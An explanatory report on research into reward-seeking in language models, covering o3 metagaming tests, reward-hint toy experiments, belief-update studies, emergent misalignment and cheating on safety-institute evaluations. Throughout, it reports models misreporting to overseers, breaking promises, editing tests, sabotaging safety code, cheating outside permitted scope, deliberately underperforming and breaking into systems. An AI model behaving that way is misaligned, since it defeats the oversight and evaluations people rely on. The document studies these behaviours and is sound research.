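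A model can think about its grader without aiming at reward. A model that aims to do the task might also consider what the tests will check, since tests are evidence of what the user wants. In a test where the model could misreport its answers to a safety board, it came to reason much more about oversight and reward, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also observed very little successful reward exploitation across the training tasks in this period. That fits poorly with the simplest version of Cotra's account, in which models learn to think about reward because it helps them exploit grading errors. Thinking about the grader may have helped in another way, such as by letting the model guess what an unclear task required.

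The alignment training that followed had uneven effects. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model in the log test had gained better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing its reasons down.

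Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. The two samples came from different models, so the rates aren't comparable.

### A request with a hint about the reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test of the same model. The prompt contains an instruction to give one kind of number, odd or even, and a hint that the other kind will earn the reward. A checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) from late in the capability training followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint did, and more often than the released o3.

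The model followed only some conspicuous hints. It ignored the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", and over training it became more likely to follow hints labelled "score" or "grade". The late checkpoint even decoded a hint written in a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable. It still sometimes followed the hint after the researchers told it that doing so was misaligned and unwanted. When they told it that a person would review its reasoning, it often concluded that this was a bluff.

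A model with only a habit of obeying whatever is in the metadata would treat a reward and a cost the same way. To explain these results, the habit would have to respond to the idea of reward under several names, even when it was disguised in different ways, and a habit that flexible is hard to distinguish from an aim. But the test is artificial, and a model might reasonably suspect that someone who puts a coded hint in a prompt wants it to solve the code.

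The released model's lower rate suggests that safety training had reduced the tendency or hidden it. The change may not last if developers then resume capability training. A passage quoted in the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that when researchers did this, reasoning about reward increased again, though they didn't study the effect in depth.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

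A model that follows its grader and a model that follows its users behave alike as long as the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believe. They first chose coding styles that don't affect whether a program works. For instance, a Python programmer can build a list with an ordinary loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension.

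They then generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, about a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what each party preferred but never how an AI responded, so neither copy had any behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks.

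The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models assumed that other parties shared it. A model that wanted to please users might then have written comprehensions because the grader liked them, assuming users did too.

If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

logit R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − logit R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

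where logit R is log(R/(1 − R)), the log odds. A positive result means that the model sided with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from o3's capability training, using three style choices and 14 sets of coding tasks. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law, the last included as a party the model had little reason to care about. On average, the model's preference for the grader over each of the others grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. Comparisons that left out the grader changed much less. If later checkpoints had merely been better at absorbing documents, those comparisons should have changed too. The growth was clear in some sets of tasks and doubtful in others.

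A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. An agent has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can complete its task only by using the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, while the other set reversed the two. These are the shares of attempts in which each checkpoint broke its promise:

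| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Reversing the documents changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint was already breaking its promise close to 87% of the time. When the documents said that the grader rewards honesty, it mostly kept its promises, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task done. A fixed habit of finishing tasks at all costs should have persisted despite that information. A test about falsifying reports gave a similar pattern.

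Højmark and colleagues used the same method to study a narrow trick in two open models, which Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues measured how far the use of comprehensions moved toward the grader's preference, averaged over its three rivals. For gpt-oss-120b, the shift was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the one that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

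The documents didn't mention editing tests, and a model that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to change how it writes lists. Rewarding one exploit therefore seems to have strengthened a more general interest in the grader. This counts against the idea that training with few kinds of faults teaches a model little more than a collection of tricks, although the effect was much smaller in Kimi K2.5.

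The method has several weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues checked it on three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in two, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. Models often failed to recall the new beliefs during complicated work, so a negative result would be weak evidence. Training on the documents might also have changed the models unintentionally. The finding that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run.

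Evidence from inside a network shows more directly whether thinking about a grader raises the score. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5. The model's internal activity differed between training tasks that were easier to exploit and those that were harder, and its unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that a model that ignored its grader would have earned less reward, though suppressing the representation might also have damaged abilities the model needed for the tasks themselves.

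### Misconduct that depends on the setting

Mallen and Shlegeris's example of a bundle is a model from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to exploit rewards, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks that it could exploit. The model learned to exploit them and also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded, such as trying to sabotage code for safety research. After standard safety training with chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools.

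We could describe this model as having a mix of motives, decent ones in conversation and worse ones in agentic work. But a single motive, getting reward, could produce much of the same pattern, because graders rewarded good conduct in chat and exploits in coding. Safety training on more varied prompts reduced the misconduct, which is consistent with both explanations. The extra variety might have spread the decent motives to more settings, or it might have taught the model that graders expect good conduct in those settings too.

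Later models have also cheated on evaluations. According to Højmark and colleagues, the evaluation group METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating on its cybersecurity evaluations if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. AISI never prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor read the models' reasoning and actions, and AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

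The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that every model in that comparison tried to cheat at least once. Some did so despite understanding the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions before taking them, and Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

We can infer little about models' motives from their cheating rates. A model may cheat rarely because it wants to do the task properly, because it can't find a way to cheat, or because it expects graders to punish cheating. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also warned that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what we can conclude from such results.

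### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

In the summer of 2026, after AI agents had broken into real computer systems during training and evaluation, the writer nostalgebraist asked why the same models behaved so well in daily use. METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating at a record rate, yet nostalgebraist used it for programming almost every day and couldn't recall it ever cheating. A model that always aimed at its score should have wasted much effort during that work looking for graders and answer keys that didn't exist.

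Nostalgebraist distinguished reflexes from flexible pursuit of reward, either of which reinforcement learning might produce. Reflexes stay the same whatever the model learns about its situation, while flexible pursuit of reward changes as the model finds out what will score well. In this report's terms, a model with only reflexes has a bundle of habits, and one that pursues reward flexibly is loss-aiming.

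Many everyday faults look like reflexes. Claude Fable 5 has prose mannerisms that probably once pleased an automated judge. If a user objects, the model can explain accurately why the mannerisms don't work on that user, but it finds it very hard to stop. A model trying to please the user, or even a judge watching the conversation, would have a reason to stop. Nostalgebraist interpreted the habit of overselling finished work as a reflex too.

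In the break-ins, by contrast, the agents tried one approach after another and adapted when one failed. Nostalgebraist explained this by saying that models pursue reward flexibly in situations that look like graded tasks and behave differently elsewhere. As informal evidence, nostalgebraist reported that Claude models given a number to maximise found solutions that scored well but achieved little else. When they were given the same criteria as a description of what was wanted, without a score, the results were much better.

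Schoen, one of the metagaming researchers, thought this relied too heavily on one person's experience. Other heavy users, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, regularly saw models exploit weak checks in ordinary coding. Schoen also doubted that models' good conduct in software design showed how they behave outside graded tasks, because companies probably use other models to grade design work too. Schoen cited the experiments with contrasting beliefs as evidence that models adapt to what they think the grader wants.

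Nostalgebraist replied that this last point was not in dispute and that the original argument had cited the same experiments. Schoen found it reasonable to say that reward-seeking depends on context and is probably less flexible in ordinary use, but considered this a much weaker claim than the essay had seemed to make. Both accept that current models sometimes adapt flexibly to a grader and that the setting affects how much they adapt. They disagree about how common such adaptation is in ordinary work and how much weight personal experience deserves. Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, takes a position between them, describing current misconduct as "somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like the pursuit of good scores.

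Another participant suggested that the length of a run might matter more than whether it looks graded. Training tasks and break-ins both involve long stretches without a human, while people who report good behaviour often check in every few minutes. Greenblatt's complaints came largely from long autonomous runs on hard tasks. Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying run length and the presence of a score independently.

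Nostalgebraist also criticised the concept of metagaming. Whether a grader lies outside the situation in a prompt depends on what the prompt's author had in mind, which the model has to guess. One of the published examples came from a question asking whether some text was part of the developers' process for overseeing the model. A model could hardly answer that without thinking about oversight. Schoen agreed that the concept needs a better definition but thought that many examples were clear, such as a model deciding not to cheat because something might be monitoring it. The criticism makes the measured rates weaker evidence about motives. It applies less to the experiments on belief, because they measure what models do, regardless of how anyone classifies their reasoning.

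### Why conduct in training can't identify the motive

If the coding model passes all 1,000 tasks, including the 20 with faulty tests, it may be pursuing reward for its own sake, pursuing reward as a means to some later purpose, or following a bundle of habits that covers the faulty tests, and it would write the same patches in each case.

Further training on the same tasks can favour one of these motives over another only through the prior. Adding tasks helps only if the motives lead to different actions on them. Such tasks are hard to design for the first two motives, because a model that wants reward as a means will take the rewarded action as long as it believes its score matters to its plans. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to the experiments on belief, argues that the problem is structural, because developers can't reward a model for not trying to get a high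 reward.

A model's written reasoning can help identify its motives, but it often omits relevant information. It may describe how to satisfy the grader without stating the motive for doing so, or it may not mention the grader at all. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about graders in 30–32% of the transcripts from two o3 checkpoints, but actions directed at the grader in 39–42%.

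### Tests that could separate the motives

To tell the motives apart, researchers have to create a situation where the motives lead to different actions. The table gives the predictions for four such tests, assuming for simplicity that the model has only one of the motives and believes what it is told.

| What researchers do | Reward for its own sake | Reward as a means | Bundle of habits |
|---|---|---|---|
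| Change the model's belief about what the grader rewards | Follows the new belief | Follows the new belief | Mostly carries on as before |
| Show the model that an old trick no longer earns anything | Drops the trick | Drops the trick | Keeps using it |
| Convince the model that its score has no effect on its long-term goals | Still tries to score well | Loses its reason to score well | Mostly carries on as before |
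| Truthfully offer a high reward for an act that will lead developers to retrain the model | Accepts | Usually refuses | Depends on which habits the offer triggers |

The first two tests distinguish flexible pursuit of a goal from habit. In the first, the late o3 checkpoint behaved much more like a model flexibly pursuing reward than like one acting from habit. In the second, Fable 5's prose mannerisms behaved like habits. These results don't conflict, because they come from different models and different kinds of behaviour, and a single model could show both flexible pursuit and habit.

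Neither of these tests can show why a model wants reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* says that the o3 results fit both reasons, but that current models probably seek reward without any further purpose. It proposes the third test, in which researchers would use synthetic documents to change what a model believes about the consequences of pleasing its graders. It also reports an early, similar attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that its developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored too well on a benchmark. This sometimes went wrong because the model concluded that the removal had already happened and did badly on purpose, believing it could no longer do well.

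Some models may already consider how training will affect their successors. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* mentions evidence that models sometimes take later checkpoints into account and that some describe these checkpoints as future versions of themselves.

A model would need this kind of reasoning to pursue reward as a means to another goal. Its presence makes that motive harder to dismiss as purely theoretical, though it doesn't show that any of these models has a hidden goal of its own.

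The fourth test is Mallen's honest test. One commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* thought the hints about odd and even numbers were already close to such a test. The commenter argued that the model revealed its misalignment by following the hints so openly, which a model with long-term plans should avoid. The post's author disagreed, because such a model might correctly judge that developers wouldn't undertake expensive retraining over misconduct in a toy problem. It might also have found that pursuing reward served its plans well during capability training, and made a habit of it. The author doubted that this version of o3 could pursue a hidden long-term goal coherently, but thought the test couldn't rule out such a goal in a more capable model.

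A valid test also requires the model to take the offer at face value. At almost any mention of reward, the late o3 checkpoint speculated at length about what the researchers wanted it to think. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that had to choose between users and graders and sided with users because graders would reward that answer. They changed models' beliefs through training partly to avoid this problem, but they are unsure whether the method will keep working, since a more capable model might notice that someone had implanted the belief.
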